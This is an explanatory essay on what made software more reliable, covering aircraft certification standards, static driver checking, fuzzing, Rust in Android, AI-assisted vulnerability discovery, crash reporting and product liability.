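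Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, explains how the standard for aircraft software works. Engineers first ask what would happen to the aircraft if a function such as fuel management stopped, went wrong or acted when it should not. If the result could prevent safe flight and landing, the software belongs to Level A. Less serious consequences put it in Levels B to D, and software whose failure would have no effect is Level E. Developers must meet 66 objectives for Level A, 65 for B, 57 for C and 28 for D. They have to write plans and requirements, review them, and trace each requirement to its code and tests. For some objectives, people outside the development team must do the checking. Developers can choose their methods.

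Level A mainly adds a stricter kind of testing. Suppose a program opens a valve only when the tank is low and the pump is running. Testers must show, for each of these conditions, that changing it alone can change whether the valve opens.

Regulators want a catastrophic failure to be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the whole life of an aircraft type. They commonly express this as one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per hour of flight. Rushby gives one derivation. A hundred aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years accumulate about 10⁷ hours. If each has ten systems with ten possible catastrophic failures apiece, there are 100 ways for disaster to happen, and the allowance for each is

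1 ÷ (10⁷ × 100) = 10⁻⁹ per hour

### Whether following the process is evidence

None of the 66 objectives measures a failure rate. They all concern whether the program is correct, and developers of more dangerous software meet more of them. In the summary of the 2007 National Academies report, the committee objected to this use of process standards, holding that nobody should call software dependable because of how it was built. Where developers of the most critical systems claimed extraordinary dependability on that basis, the committee thought the claims "unsubstantiated, and perhaps irresponsible". It wanted developers to make what amounts to a safety case, supported by tests and analysis of the product itself. It still gave process a role, because developers need disciplined records to show that the software in service is the software that was tested.

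Rushby offers the best available answer to the objection, building on work by Bertolino, Strigini and Littlewood. Call software perfect if it will never cause a safety failure, however long it runs. Let q be the probability that the software is not perfect, and f the probability that it fails on a given occasion if it is not. Perfect software never fails, so

P(failure) ≤ q × f

Reviews and traced requirements can lower q without anyone observing a failure rate, so evidence about process can support a claim about reliability. Nuclear regulators don't count this evidence. They set q to 1 and ask for enough random testing to show that f is below about one in a thousand. Aircraft certifiers in effect set f to 1, so the process has to justify a q of around 10⁻⁹.

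Rushby doubts that it does. Judging by several serious incidents involving software, he put the failure rate of recent aircraft software at perhaps 10⁻⁷ per hour, or worse. Aircraft also undergo a great deal of whole-system testing, which might bring f down to 10⁻³. On these rough figures, q would be about 10⁻⁴, which would be impressive for any process but is 100,000 times higher than certifiers need.

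Defenders of aviation's standards can point to its safety record. When Rushby revised his paper in 2012, no crash in passenger service had been attributed to software error. Warning systems that depend on software had also nearly eliminated accidents in which pilots fly a sound aircraft into the ground, which once caused half of all aviation deaths. In 2018 and 2019, however, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people, after flight-control software that relied on a single faulty sensor repeatedly pushed the nose down. The software did what its requirements specified, which fits the pattern Rushby had seen in earlier incidents, essentially all of which came from bad requirements and none from programming errors.

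That pattern is some evidence that DO-178B works for code, where most of its objectives apply, but it is harder to show that the standard caused the good record. According to Rushby, software had caused no crash before 1982 either, although aircraft carried far less of it then. There is no measured improvement, so a time lag can't be calculated. Medical devices, which had no uniform standard, did worse, but they differ from aircraft in many other ways. Aviation has few suppliers, most of them with long experience. Designs change slowly, and investigators study every accident and publish what they learn. The National Research Council credited the industry's careful culture and thought the standard might do much of its good by encouraging it.

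One comparison isolates the effect of part of the standard. In a 2001 study that the committee cites, German and Mooney examined software certified to Level A and Level B and found no discernible difference in the remaining defects, many of which were serious and relevant to safety. The stricter testing at Level A therefore seems to have added little. In a survey that the committee also cites, 59 per cent of respondents said this testing rarely revealed errors and 12 per cent said it never did, while 75 per cent called its cost and time substantial or nearly prohibitive. Rushby warns against dropping the testing on those grounds alone, because it also forces developers to write very detailed requirements and exposes code that no requirement calls for.

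He concluded that nobody knows exactly how well the standard works, or why, but he thought a change in the industry could help to settle the question. Aircraft makers had begun to outsource much of their software work to companies with no tradition of safety, and to supervise them less closely. These suppliers must meet the same objectives as the old ones. If their software proves just as reliable, the standard contributes more to that reliability than the culture around it.

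## The case for tools and safer languages

Programmers in well-run organisations still write one item too many into a list or forget to release a lock. In the Wisconsin tests, mistakes with pointers and arrays were still common after thirty years. Supporters of tools conclude that no process will prevent such mistakes, so machines should catch them or a safer language should make them impossible. A machine can examine every line of every program without starting to miss errors after two hours, as Fagan's inspectors did.

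### Checking drivers against rules

Windows relies on hardware makers to write drivers for their own devices, and a mistake in a driver can stop the whole computer. *Improving the Reliability of Commodity Operating Systems* (Swift, Bershad and Levy) attributes 85 per cent of recently reported failures in Windows XP to drivers. *Thorough Static Analysis of Device Drivers* (Ball, Bounimova and colleagues, 2006) partly blames Windows itself, because programmers had to master complex rules about how a driver may call the operating system.

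One of these rules concerns locks. A driver takes a lock before it changes data that another part of the system might be using, and releases it afterwards. If the driver tries to take a lock that it already holds, it waits for itself forever and the computer hangs. Suppose a driver does the following, and the number of waiting requests doesn't change in the meantime:

1. Take the lock.
2. If any requests are waiting, release the lock.
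3. If any requests are waiting, take the lock.
4. Release the lock.

This driver obeys the rule, but a tool that looked at each line separately could not tell. Microsoft Research began a project called SLAM in early 2000 to check such rules without running the driver. *A Decade of Software Model Checking with SLAM*, a retrospective by the project's researchers, works through a similar example. On the driver above, the method goes like this:

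- **Add a monitor.** SLAM adds a variable that records whether the driver holds the lock, and an error point that the program reaches if it takes the lock while holding it.
- **Abstract.** SLAM builds a simpler program with the same branches, which keeps only a few true-or-false facts. At first it keeps one, "the driver holds the lock". The number of waiting requests is gone, so any branch that depended on it can go either way.
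- **Find a suspect path.** SLAM explores every path through the simple program. One path reaches the error point: it skips the release in line 2, then takes the lock again in line 3.
- **Check the path against the real driver.** The path requires that no requests are waiting at line 2 and that some are waiting at line 3. A theorem prover, a program that searches for logical proofs, establishes that this is impossible, so the alarm is false.
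- **Refine.** SLAM adds the fact "requests are waiting" to the simple program and explores it again. Lines 2 and 3 now agree, and no path reaches the error point.

This proves that the driver never takes the lock twice. The simple program can do everything the real one can, and more, so if it can't reach the error, neither can the driver. This meets Dijkstra's objection to testing, because nobody has to try every possible number of requests. If the theorem prover had found numbers that made the path possible, the tool would have shown the programmer a real defect and the steps that lead to it.

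In principle SLAM can keep refining forever, so Microsoft stopped any run that took more than 20 minutes. In one trial, its engineers checked 100 drivers against 80 rules. The 8,000 runs took about 30 hours on an eight-core machine, and more than 97 per cent gave a definite answer.

People still had to write the rules, and a senior manager complained early on that this took a Ph.D., so the team drew up guidelines for writing them. Software engineers and interns with no background in formal verification wrote or revised 150 of the more than 210 rules that Microsoft released with Windows 7 in 2009. Writing rules was worth the effort because each one applied to thousands of drivers. It also improved the interface, because when designers of a newer set of driver functions could not state a rule naturally, they tried to change the functions.

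### Did the driver checks work?

Programmers soon ignore a tool that keeps raising false alarms. Ball, Bounimova and colleagues report in *SLAM2* that false alarms fell from 25.7 per cent to under 4 per cent for the older of two families of driver. Each figure appears to be the sum of two percentages with different denominators. In the earlier release, 6 per cent of all checks ended without an answer and 19.7 per cent of reported defects were not real.

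In the earlier release, 31 of 157 reported defects were false, compared with only 2 of 512 in the later one. Part of the improvement came from better rules and better models of the rest of Windows, since with them even the old engine was wrong about only 51 of 564. Some of the test drivers contained planted defects, which may have made the tool look better than it was. According to the retrospective, only about 90 per cent of the defects reported in the same family of drivers were real.

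This was good enough for Microsoft to require the check for all the drivers it produced for Windows 7. The team ran it late in development, after every other tool, and still found 270 real defects in 140 drivers. Microsoft fixed them all. The check had taken nine years to go from research project to requirement.

The 270 defects are strong evidence that the tool found mistakes other methods had missed, but weaker evidence about how often Windows crashed. Microsoft could not impose the check in the same way on other companies, and the retrospective has no reliable data on defects in their drivers. It also counts the defects found but doesn't estimate how many crashes fixing them prevented.

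SLAM suited drivers because they are short and break rules mainly by doing things in the wrong order. It could not handle programs with hundreds of thousands of lines, or prove properties that depended on complicated data structures. Microsoft's *Static Driver Verifier Concepts* says that the company no longer supports the tool and that its main static analysis tool for drivers is now CodeQL, which searches program text with written queries. Microsoft now requires a CodeQL analysis in its hardware compatibility programme, so the demand for static analysis has continued after SLAM and spread to outside manufacturers.

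### Random tests with feedback

Static analysis needs a rule for each kind of mistake, while fuzzing needs only for the mistake to crash the program. But purely random input rarely passes a program's first checks. Suppose an image viewer opens a file only if its first four bytes match a particular code. Random bytes match about once in 4.3 billion (2^32) tries. Otherwise, the viewer rejects the file before running the code that decodes the image.

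Coverage-guided fuzzing gets past such checks by tracking which parts of the program each input reaches. The compiler adds a counter to every branch of the program. The fuzzer makes a small random change to a sample file, runs the program on the result and reads the counters. If the changed file reached a branch that no earlier file had, the fuzzer keeps it to make further changes later. It also saves every file that causes a crash or a hang, and discards the rest. It repeats this process many times a second.

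If the viewer compares the four bytes one at a time, a file with the right first byte gets one branch further than the others, so the fuzzer keeps it and can then look for the second. Each byte needs about 256 random changes in the right place, so all four need roughly a thousand instead of 4.3 billion. Testers usually add checks that stop the program as soon as it touches the wrong memory, because many such errors would otherwise do no visible harm during the test.

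Google began offering this as a free service to open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and use, in December 2016. Chang, Arya and colleagues (2017) report in *OSS-Fuzz* that after five months the service was running 10 trillion test inputs a day on 47 projects and had found over 1,000 bugs, 264 of them potential vulnerabilities. By August 2023, according to the project's own description, reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, 1,000 projects had repaired more than 10,000 vulnerabilities and 36,000 other bugs with the service's help. A later summary, *OSS-Fuzz Delivers Continuous Fuzzing for 1,000+ OSS Projects*, gives totals of 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs by May 2025.

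These are very large numbers of real repairs, but they don't measure a failure rate. The service also finds bugs only in the code it reaches. For each part of a project, somebody has to write a fuzz target, a short program that passes the random input to the code under test. Google later had a language model write some of them. SC Media reports that these targets reached more than 370,000 additional lines in 272 projects and exposed 26 bugs that Google said it could not have found without them.

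A faulty fuzzing target can hide a defect for years. FuzzingBrain's *What Changed Since the Last Campaign* describes a memory error in OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the internet's traffic. The error had been there for 25 years, and the team found it when they repaired a broken target.

### How Rust rules out memory errors

In C and C++, a program can write past the end of an array, or go on using memory after giving it back. Attackers can turn either mistake into control of the machine. Java avoids most of these errors by having a separate part of the system work out, while the program runs, which memory is no longer in use. That costs speed and control that the lowest layers of an operating system can't always spare. Rust, whose first stable version appeared in 2015, moves most of the work to the compiler, which checks the program against three rules before anyone can run it:

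- Each piece of data has exactly one owner, which is a variable. When the owner goes out of use, the program frees the memory, once.
- A programmer can move data to a new owner, but the compiler then rejects any later use of the old name.
- Other code can borrow the data without owning it. There can be many readers at a time or a single writer, never both, and no borrower can outlast the owner.

Suppose the hotel's program keeps a reference to the first booking in a list, adds a new booking, and then uses the reference to print the first one. If the list has run out of room, adding a booking copies the whole list to a larger block of memory and frees the old block. In C++, the reference then points to freed memory, so the program may print rubbish, crash or appear to work. Rust's compiler rejects the program because it changes the list while a reference to one of its bookings is still in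 use.

When the compiler can't determine whether a position lies inside an array, the program checks as it runs and stops if the position is outside. Stopping is still a failure, but an attacker can't use it to read or overwrite other data. Programmers can mark a block of code as "unsafe", which lets them do a few things that the compiler can't check, such as working directly with hardware or with code written in C. About 4 per cent of Android's Rust code is in such blocks.

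### Android's results

*Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that memory-safety flaws fell below 20 per cent of Android's vulnerabilities for the first time in 2025. The usual figure in the industry is about 70 per cent. Google had concentrated on writing new code in safer languages, and in 2025 its programmers added slightly more lines of Rust to Android than of C++, after subtracting deleted lines.

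Android had about 5 million lines of Rust with one known memory-safety vulnerability, or 0.2 per million lines, compared with a historical rate of about 1,000 per million in its C and C++ code. Google found the Rust vulnerability before any public release. A mistake in unsafe code allowed an image decoder to write past the end of its memory. Android's memory manager also places inaccessible zones around large blocks of memory, so the faulty write would have caused a crash without helping an attacker.

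A rate based on one case is very uncertain, but chance can't explain a gap this wide. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the expected number of cases extends up to 5.6, which would still be only 1.1 per million lines. The code's age is a more serious problem for the comparison, because researchers have been attacking Android's C and C++ for many years, while most of its Rust is recent. But even if they have so far found only one in a hundred of the Rust vulnerabilities, the true density would be 20 per million lines, a fiftieth of the figure for C and C++.

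Rust also seems to have reduced other kinds of mistake. Google's programmers had to withdraw medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes of those sizes. Rust changes also needed about 20 per cent fewer revisions and spent 25 per cent less time in review.

Vander Stoep compared changes of similar size, all by Android platform developers, many of whom write both languages. But the changes were not randomly assigned to a language. Programmers may choose Rust for new, self-contained parts and C++ for changes to complicated old ones, where anyone would make more mistakes. This could explain some of the difference in withdrawals, but it is much less likely to explain a thousandfold difference in memory errors, which Rust was designed to prevent.

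Of the results in favour of tools, Android's comes closest to passing all three tests of cause. Memory errors fell as a share of Android's vulnerabilities as developers wrote less new code in unsafe languages, and the code that didn't change language provides a comparison within the same product. One weakness is that this share, the headline figure, would also fall if other kinds of vulnerability became more common.

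Other projects have less to gain from memory-safe languages. curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet, has many billion installations and is written in C. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, counts 81 confirmed vulnerabilities in curl in 2026 and estimates in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that a memory-safe language would have prevented 14 of them, or 17 per cent. curl's programmers already fuzz it continuously and use many other checks, so they may have removed most of the memory errors by other means. Stenberg also opposes rewriting the program. Someone had AI agents translate it into Rust for about $8,600, and Stenberg's team fixed some 200 bugs in the original while the agents worked.

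### What AI systems find

Language models can look for mistakes that break no written rule and cause no crash. Stenberg (2026) notes in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* that they can take a program's comments into account, apply knowledge of internet protocols, and examine code that doesn't compile. In 2025, however, many of the AI-assisted reports he received were worthless, and some described functions that did not exist. These worthless reports led curl to end its cash rewards for vulnerability reports on 1 February 2026.

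The reports changed within weeks. Stenberg writes in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that the junk reports had almost stopped by April. Reports were arriving at about double the 2025 rate, and around 15 or 16 per cent of them identified real vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as before AI.

Mozilla's result is one of the clearest because it repaired its own program. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's account of its effort to secure important software, reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of the Firefox browser while testing the AI model Claude Mythos Preview. That was over ten times as many as Mozilla had found two Firefox versions earlier with an older model.

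The largest public count, in Anthropic (2026), covers open-source software and lists 37,966 possible vulnerabilities that Anthropic's models found between November 2025 and 2 November 2026. Outside security firms hired by Anthropic had checked 6,376 and confirmed 6,009, or 94 per cent. Anthropic had reported 5,087, most without an outside check, to the maintainers of 680 projects, and knew of 629 that maintainers had patched.

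The maintainers of curl reviewed 45 vulnerabilities that an Anthropic service reported to them in November, and confirmed five, or 11 per cent. The gap between 94 and 11 per cent comes mostly from how "vulnerability" is defined. The maintainers judged that another 36 reports described real bugs that did not threaten security, so 41 of the 45, or 91 per cent, identified a real fault. Of the other four, one had the problem backwards, and its proposed fix would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

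Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found a similar gap in severity ratings. Among findings that both Claude and a project's maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5 per cent high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3 per cent that way. Garrity also noticed that Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patched findings when its detailed ledger listed 202. The models clearly find many real defects, but totals of "critical vulnerabilities" based on a model's own ratings are probably much too high.

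Stenberg observes that AI systems tend to find flaws that no user has run into. In Hoare's terms, these flaws are mosquitoes that hardly ever bite. Fixing them should do little for everyday reliability but more for security, if maintainers act before attackers with similar models find the same flaws.

Maintainers have not kept up with the vulnerabilities reported to them. Anthropic's figures for 22 May 2026, recorded by the security project Openwall (2026), show 1,596 vulnerabilities reported and 97 patched. By November maintainers had patched more than six times as many, but the number of reported vulnerabilities with no known patch had risen from 1,499 to 4,458. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

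Most of the work is judging the reports. Stenberg says this takes hours to days for each one, and the repair is then usually quick. He quotes a calculation by the company Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of a large business program cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at half an hour each would cost about $128,000 in engineers' time.

Sending maintainers fewer and better bug reports helps. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. AI can also write the repairs, but people still have to check them. In one study, about half of the AI-written security patches failed; Bressers (2026) interviews a co-author in *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet*.

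### Mistakes that no tool can see

SLAM could prove that a driver never takes a lock twice, but not that the driver prints the right page. Proving that would require someone to define exactly what "the right page" means. Formal proof has spread mainly where no such definition is needed, as with rules about locks or memory, which are the same for every program. When Hoare joined Microsoft after retiring from university, he found programmers using assertions, the logical statements on which his proofs depended, in overnight tests, so that a failure would show up close to the mistake that caused it. He came to think that he had been wrong to set proof against testing, since each adds evidence that the other lacks.

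Some requirements may be impossible to state exactly. Shaw (2026), in *Correctness, confidence, and context*, argues that nobody has written down much of what people need from a system, and that developers check data less often than code. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a flawed configuration file that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. The company changed only data that night, and had validated its last code release in February.

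According to the National Research Council, few failures other than security failures begin in the code, which limits how much of the overall improvement tools can explain. No memory-safety rule or fuzzer would have flagged a problem in the Boeing 737 MAX's software. The strongest evidence for tools concerns security. Even for coding mistakes the evidence is mixed, since Palix and colleagues gave automatic checkers little credit for the improvement in Linux.

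### Who paid

Good tools have often gone unused. Many Unix vendors seem to have ignored the fuzzing programs that Miller's group gave away. In each of the successes, a large company eventually paid for adoption.

| Tool | Starting point | Early measured result | Lag | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLAM | Research begins, 2000 | 270 defects found in Windows 7 drivers, 2009 | 9 years | Microsoft |
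| Fuzzing | Wisconsin results, 1990 | Over 1,000 bugs found in 47 projects, 2017 | 27 years | Google |
| Rust | First stable version, 2015 | Memory errors under 20% of Android vulnerabilities, 2025 | 10 years | Google |
| AI search of open-source code | Anthropic's count begins, November 2025 | 629 vulnerabilities patched, November 2026 | 1 year | Anthropic for the search, maintainers for most of the repair |

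Part of each delay was technical. Fuzzers had no feedback in 1990, and theorem provers were far too slow. But once Google supplied the computers and engineers, fuzzing found its first thousand bugs in five months. Much of the 27-year wait was therefore probably for someone with a reason to pay. Microsoft had a reason because users who saw a crash were likely to blame Windows, no matter who had written the driver. Google adopted Rust to protect its own operating system. It also supplied the testing for open-source projects and offered rewards to those that joined.

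Anthropic reports that businesses using one of its tools patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, far more than open-source maintainers patched in months. It says this is largely because the businesses were fixing their own code, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers.

curl's maintainers were so tired by the summer of 2026 that they refused all vulnerability reports for the month of July, except from customers who paid for support. Stenberg, in *All posts by Daniel Stenberg*, thought this might give worried companies a reason to sign up. None did.

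## The case for learning from failures in use

Another explanation for reliable software is that programs improved mostly because users ran into flaws, and makers could see how their programs failed and change them afterwards.

### Why a few repairs help so much

Hoare had noticed that when programmers fix the defects they happen to encounter, they soon find new ones less often. To explain this, he conjectured that some defects cause failures at once, while many more hardly ever do.

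His reason was that people use even general-purpose programs in much the same ways every day, so the programs follow only a tiny proportion of the possible paths through their code. When a customer installs an updated system, the first runs of the customer's existing programs expose nearly all the errors. Error reports then fall to a low, almost constant rate. Programmers also keep a test for each failure customers have found and run it on later versions, because changes easily bring old defects back.

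At that stage, Hoare wrote, analysis of a typical new error often suggested that it would not occur again for 5,000 years. Suppose customers still find 100 such errors a year. If the program contains N of them and each occurs once in 5,000 years, then

N ÷ 5,000 = 100, so N = 500,000

Repairing 100 such errors a year would remove 100,000 in a thousand years but lower the failure rate by only 20 per cent, even if no repair introduced a new defect. Hoare thought both customer and supplier were better off leaving these errors alone.

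Edward Adams of IBM published evidence for this pattern in 1984. He examined every failure report for nine of the company's most widely used products over several years and traced each to its origin. *Engineering Software Under Statistical Quality-Control* (Cobb and Mills, 1990) summarises his results by how often each defect makes the program fail for a typical user.

| Average years of use between failures | Share of defects | Share of failures |
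|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 33.4% | 0.8% |
| 1,580 | 28.2% | 2.1% |
| 500 | 18.7% | 4.4% |
| 158 | 10.6% | 7.9% |
| 50 | 5.2% | 12.3% |
| 15.8 | 2.5% | 18.7% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 23.7% |
| 1.58 | 0.4% | 30.0% |

The two classes of defect that cause failures most often account for 53.7 per cent of the failures and need only 1.4 per cent of the repairs. Repairing the two classes that cause failures least often would take 61.6 per cent of the repairs and prevent 2.9 per cent of the failures. The distribution of defects was nearly the same in all nine products. It slopes gradually, so Hoare's two kinds of mosquito are a simplification, but a small share of the repairs would still prevent most of the failures.

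To get a thousand years, Hoare also had to assume that a defect appears once in 5,000 years among all customers together, whereas Adams's 5,000 years are years of use by one user. If 1,000 customers use a program constantly, and each would meet a given defect once in 5,000 years, one of them meets it about every five years. A hundred errors a year would then imply about 500 defects instead of 500,000, and repairing 100 of them would cut the failure rate by a fifth in a year. A maker can therefore learn from rare failures faster when more users report to the same place.

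### How Windows Error Reporting works

In the 1990s Microsoft's customers had no good way to report a crash. They read the numbers on the screen to support staff over the telephone, and the staff compiled monthly lists from which programmers learned very little. Hardcore Software's *BSoD to Watson*, an insider's history of Microsoft, recounts how the programmer Kirk Glerum proposed an alternative in a two-page memo in December 1998. A crashed program would contact Microsoft over the web and either download a fix or send the information needed to make one.

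Glerum, Kinshumann and colleagues (2009), in *Debugging in the (Very) Large*, describe the system that resulted, Windows Error Reporting. It started in 1999, and ten years later it was running on about a billion computers. A crash goes through these steps:

1. The computer labels the crash with the program's name, the part that failed and the position of the failing instruction. If the user agrees, it sends the label to Microsoft.
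2. A server adds one to the count for that label. Over 90 per cent of reports end here, because Microsoft already has enough data about that crash.
3. If programmers need more, the server asks for a small extract of the computer's memory. It applies some 500 rules of thumb to find the likely culprit, and regroups the crashes so that each group comes, as far as possible, from one defect.
4. Programmers start with the largest groups. They can ask for log files or a full copy of the memory the next time the same crash happens somewhere.
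5. Once a repair exists, the server directs anyone whose crash belongs to that group to it. Microsoft can also send the repair to other computers through Windows Update, its service for delivering changes over the internet.

The system sometimes puts reports in the wrong group. It may have done so with as many as 37 per cent of reports from an early version of PowerPoint, mainly by splitting reports of one defect among several groups. That makes a common defect look rarer than it is.

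Large numbers of crash reports can also reveal a cause that no single report shows. Microsoft once received many reports of crashes in the part of Windows that records events. The memory extracts did not explain them, but 96 per cent of the affected computers had a particular driver from another company, far above the driver's market share. The driver's maker checked its code again and found the defect. On a billion computers in constant use, even a defect that occurs once in 5,000 years of use would occur 200,000 times a year.

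### What the reports changed

A small share of the defects caused a large share of the crashes, as Adams's data would suggest. Microsoft's *Watson*, a manager's account from 2004, mentions a single defect that caused 27 per cent of the crashes in one Office application. When 9,000 Microsoft employees tried an early version of Office 2010, the 20 most reported defects accounted for 30 to 50 per cent of reports, according to the later journal version of *Debugging in the (Very) Large*. Within three weeks, programmers had fixed the defects behind more than 22 per cent of the reports. For Windows as a whole, Microsoft's *How many failure reports does a bug have to get before Windows* (2010) gives a rule of thumb that 1 per cent of the defects cause half the crashes.

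The system also caught defects that other methods had missed. Before Windows Vista went on sale, programmers fixed over 100,000 defects that static analysis and similar tools had found. Microsoft then gave trial versions to outside users, and their crash reports led to fixes for another 5,000 defects, each of which had already made somebody's computer fail.

Programmers were 4.5 to 5.1 times more likely to fix a bug reported automatically than one reported by a person. Glerum and colleagues explain that an automatic report records the program's internal state, whereas a person can describe only the symptoms. Some of the gap may also exist because people report minor annoyances as well, which programmers can more easily ignore.

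It is harder to show that Windows as a whole crashed less. Between January 2003 and January 2009, the number of reports grew 30-fold, while the number of computers connecting to Windows Update grew 13-fold. Glerum and colleagues write that errors per user were still falling. Vista reported more kinds of failure than Windows XP, and its users submitted 70 to 80 per cent of their reports, against 40 to 50 per cent on XP.

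Glerum and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by comparing driver crashes with hardware crashes on Windows XP in March 2004, 2005 and 2006. Relative to hardware crashes, driver crashes fell every year in all but two classes of driver. The exceptions were storage drivers, for which they had no explanation, and anti-virus drivers. Anti-virus companies constantly rewrite their software, so they keep adding new defects. If hardware kept failing at the same rate, the other drivers became more reliable, but Glerum and colleagues could not prove that the hardware failure rate was constant. Microsoft's pre-release checks on drivers may also have helped.

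Individual fixes provide clearer evidence. In 2007 computers with a particular processor began to send crash reports. The manufacturer already knew about the fault, but did not know how often it occurred until Microsoft showed it the data. It released a fix, and within two days reports had dropped to 20 per cent of their peak.

The same year, one driver maker began to use the reports and dealt with its top 20 problems in 30 days. Within five months, the share of Windows kernel crashes caused by its driver fell from 7.6 to 3.8 per cent. If the driver had not improved, crashes from all other causes would have had to double to explain that drop. Microsoft's staff chose these examples, but few results for standards or tools connect a cause so directly with fewer failures.

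Such repairs took days or months, but the reporting system they relied on took decades to arrive. Perlis suggested in 1968 that delivered software should report on its own performance. Microsoft began collecting reports in 1999. The earliest general fall in errors per user that Glerum and colleagues mention came with an update to Windows XP in August 2004, about five years after collection began and 36 years after Perlis's suggestion. For most of that time, the main obstacle was probably the lack of widespread internet access.

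Microsoft also had a motive to fix crashes, because its support staff got more calls about crashes than about anything else. It gave other companies a motive by requiring them to sign up for the reports before they could use the Windows 7 logo.

### Making failures harmless

Over-engineering, in Hoare's sense, limits the harm that failures do. It is like building a beam to carry several times its worst expected load. As memory and computing power became cheaper, programmers could check again for cases that other code should already have excluded, limit how long a program waits for an answer, and make it ignore messages that look implausible.

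Telephone exchanges went further by using separate programs, called audits, to inspect the tables that controlled the running system and reset any suspicious entry to a safe value. Hoare reports that these audits lengthened the average time between crashes from hours to months. An exchange can occasionally lose data without anyone noticing, but he thought the method unsuitable for air traffic control.

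After a crash, the system can return to a recent valid state. Suppose one system crashes every day and restarts in a second, while another crashes once a year and takes a day to repair. The first fails 365 times as often but is down for about six minutes a year, compared with 24 hours for the second.

Fast recovery can make it harder to learn from failures. Hoare points out that a quick restart leaves far too little time to record the information needed to tell a software fault from a temporary hardware fault, so programmers may never find the defect. Office avoided this conflict by recovering the user's document after a crash and also offering to send a report. Extra checks also add code, which can contain defects of its own.

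### Updates and staged release

Releasing a program in stages lets its maker find common defects while few people are using it, but rare defects can still reach the public. Microsoft released Office 2010 first to 9,000 employees, then to customers as a preview, and only later put it on general sale. If a defect affects one user in 1,000 each month, about nine of those employees will meet it in the first month. If it affects one in a million, there is less than a 1 per cent chance that any of them will.

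Releasing an update to a small group first matters more when updates are automatic, because they can spread a mistake as fast as a fix. CrowdStrike's flawed file crashed computers so quickly that releasing it to a few thousand of them first would probably have exposed the problem.

Repairs often introduce new defects. Cobb and Mills report that Adams traced most failures to an earlier attempt to fix something else. They had a reason to stress this finding, because they were promoting a method that replaces debugging with logical argument. But maintenance also introduced most of the software defects behind the medical recalls of the 1990s. Adams thought that, once code had seen hundreds of months of use, a typical user should generally wait for a defect to cause trouble before installing the repair. That advice doesn't suit repairs to security vulnerabilities, because the trouble may be an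 attack.

### Why older code has fewer defects

If use exposes defects and programmers repair them, code should improve with age. *Predicting Fault Incidence Using Software Change History* (Graves, Karr and colleagues, 1998) studied 80 modules of a telephone switching system, totaling 1.5 million lines. A module that was on average a year older than an otherwise similar one had about a third fewer faults over the next two years. The number of times programmers had changed a module predicted its faults better than its length did, and large, recent changes added the most to the predicted number of faults.

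However, only 15 per cent of these faults came from systems in customers' hands. Developers found the rest in versions still under development. The result therefore supports the claim that changes introduce defects more strongly than the claim that users expose them. It fits Hoare's observation that the error rate often rises sharply when a new version arrives.

Google (2024) found a similar pattern for vulnerabilities, which it describes with an exponential decline. If a vulnerability survives for L years on average, the density d after t years is

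d(t) = d(0) × e^(−t/L)

In Android and the Chromium browser, the average lifetime of a vulnerability, L, is about 2.5 years, so new code has 7.4 times as many vulnerabilities per line as five-year-old code. A 2022 study of open-source programs found longer lifetimes, which reduce that ratio to 3.4.

This helps to explain Android's results. Memory-safety flaws fell from 76 per cent of its vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24 per cent in 2024, although most of its code was still in unsafe languages. Safer languages reduced the number of new flaws, while programmers kept removing old ones from the C and C++ code. Some of the improvement that seems due to Rust therefore depended on years of ordinary repair. But Google does not think repair alone would have been enough, because programmers writing in unsafe languages kept adding new vulnerabilities.

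Researchers can measure lifetimes only for vulnerabilities that someone has found, so old code may be less safe than it appears from these figures. The memory error in OpenSSL lasted 25 years because no test had reached it.

### When failures teach too little

Learning from use works best when failures are visible, frequent, recoverable and cheap to repair. Office programs and telephone exchanges met these conditions unusually well.

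Windows can detect a crash, but not that a hotel's program has subtracted a discount twice. A program that follows a misunderstood requirement may not crash. Someone has to notice the wrong result and complain, and programmers are much less likely to act on complaints from people than on automatic crash reports. Attackers don't report the vulnerabilities they use, although Microsoft has identified some attacks from the crashes they caused.

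Software with few users may run for decades before a rare defect appears, and the first failure may be a disaster. A second Boeing 737 MAX crashed before Boeing had corrected the software that brought down the first.

A fault is cheap to repair when a programmer can find the faulty line and send out a correction over the internet. Repair costs far more when the maker has to recall a device. Incident reports about AI models are harder to act on because developers usually can't find a faulty line.

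Learning from failures in use also cannot explain much of aviation's good record. For decades, no crashes were blamed on software errors, so manufacturers had only lesser incidents to learn from.

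## The case for liability

Microsoft had a financial reason to fix crashes, even without court rulings, because it paid the support staff whom customers called about them. Most failures cost a software maker much less. If a hotel's program subtracts a discount twice, the hotel loses the money, and the maker may never hear about it. Supporters of liability want the law to make the company that wrote the program pay for such losses. They can cite Hoare's remark that charging losses to the producer reduces error rates in any industry, although he gave no figures and didn't say that courts had to do it.

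### Who has a reason to be careful

Suppose a defect has a 2 per cent chance of costing the hotel $100,000 this year, and the maker could remove it for $1,000. The expected loss is $2,000, so the repair is worth making. But if the maker has to bear only a share s of any loss, the repair saves it

s × 0.02 × $100,000 = s × $2,000

A maker that thinks only about this year's liability will therefore pay for the repair only if s is more than one half.

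The hotel can take precautions too, such as checking its bills, and it bears the remaining share, 1 − s. A higher s gives the maker more reason to be careful and the hotel less. Economists call the hotel's weaker incentive moral hazard. *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2008) uses a model of this kind, in which no split of the loss gives both sides a full incentive to take care.

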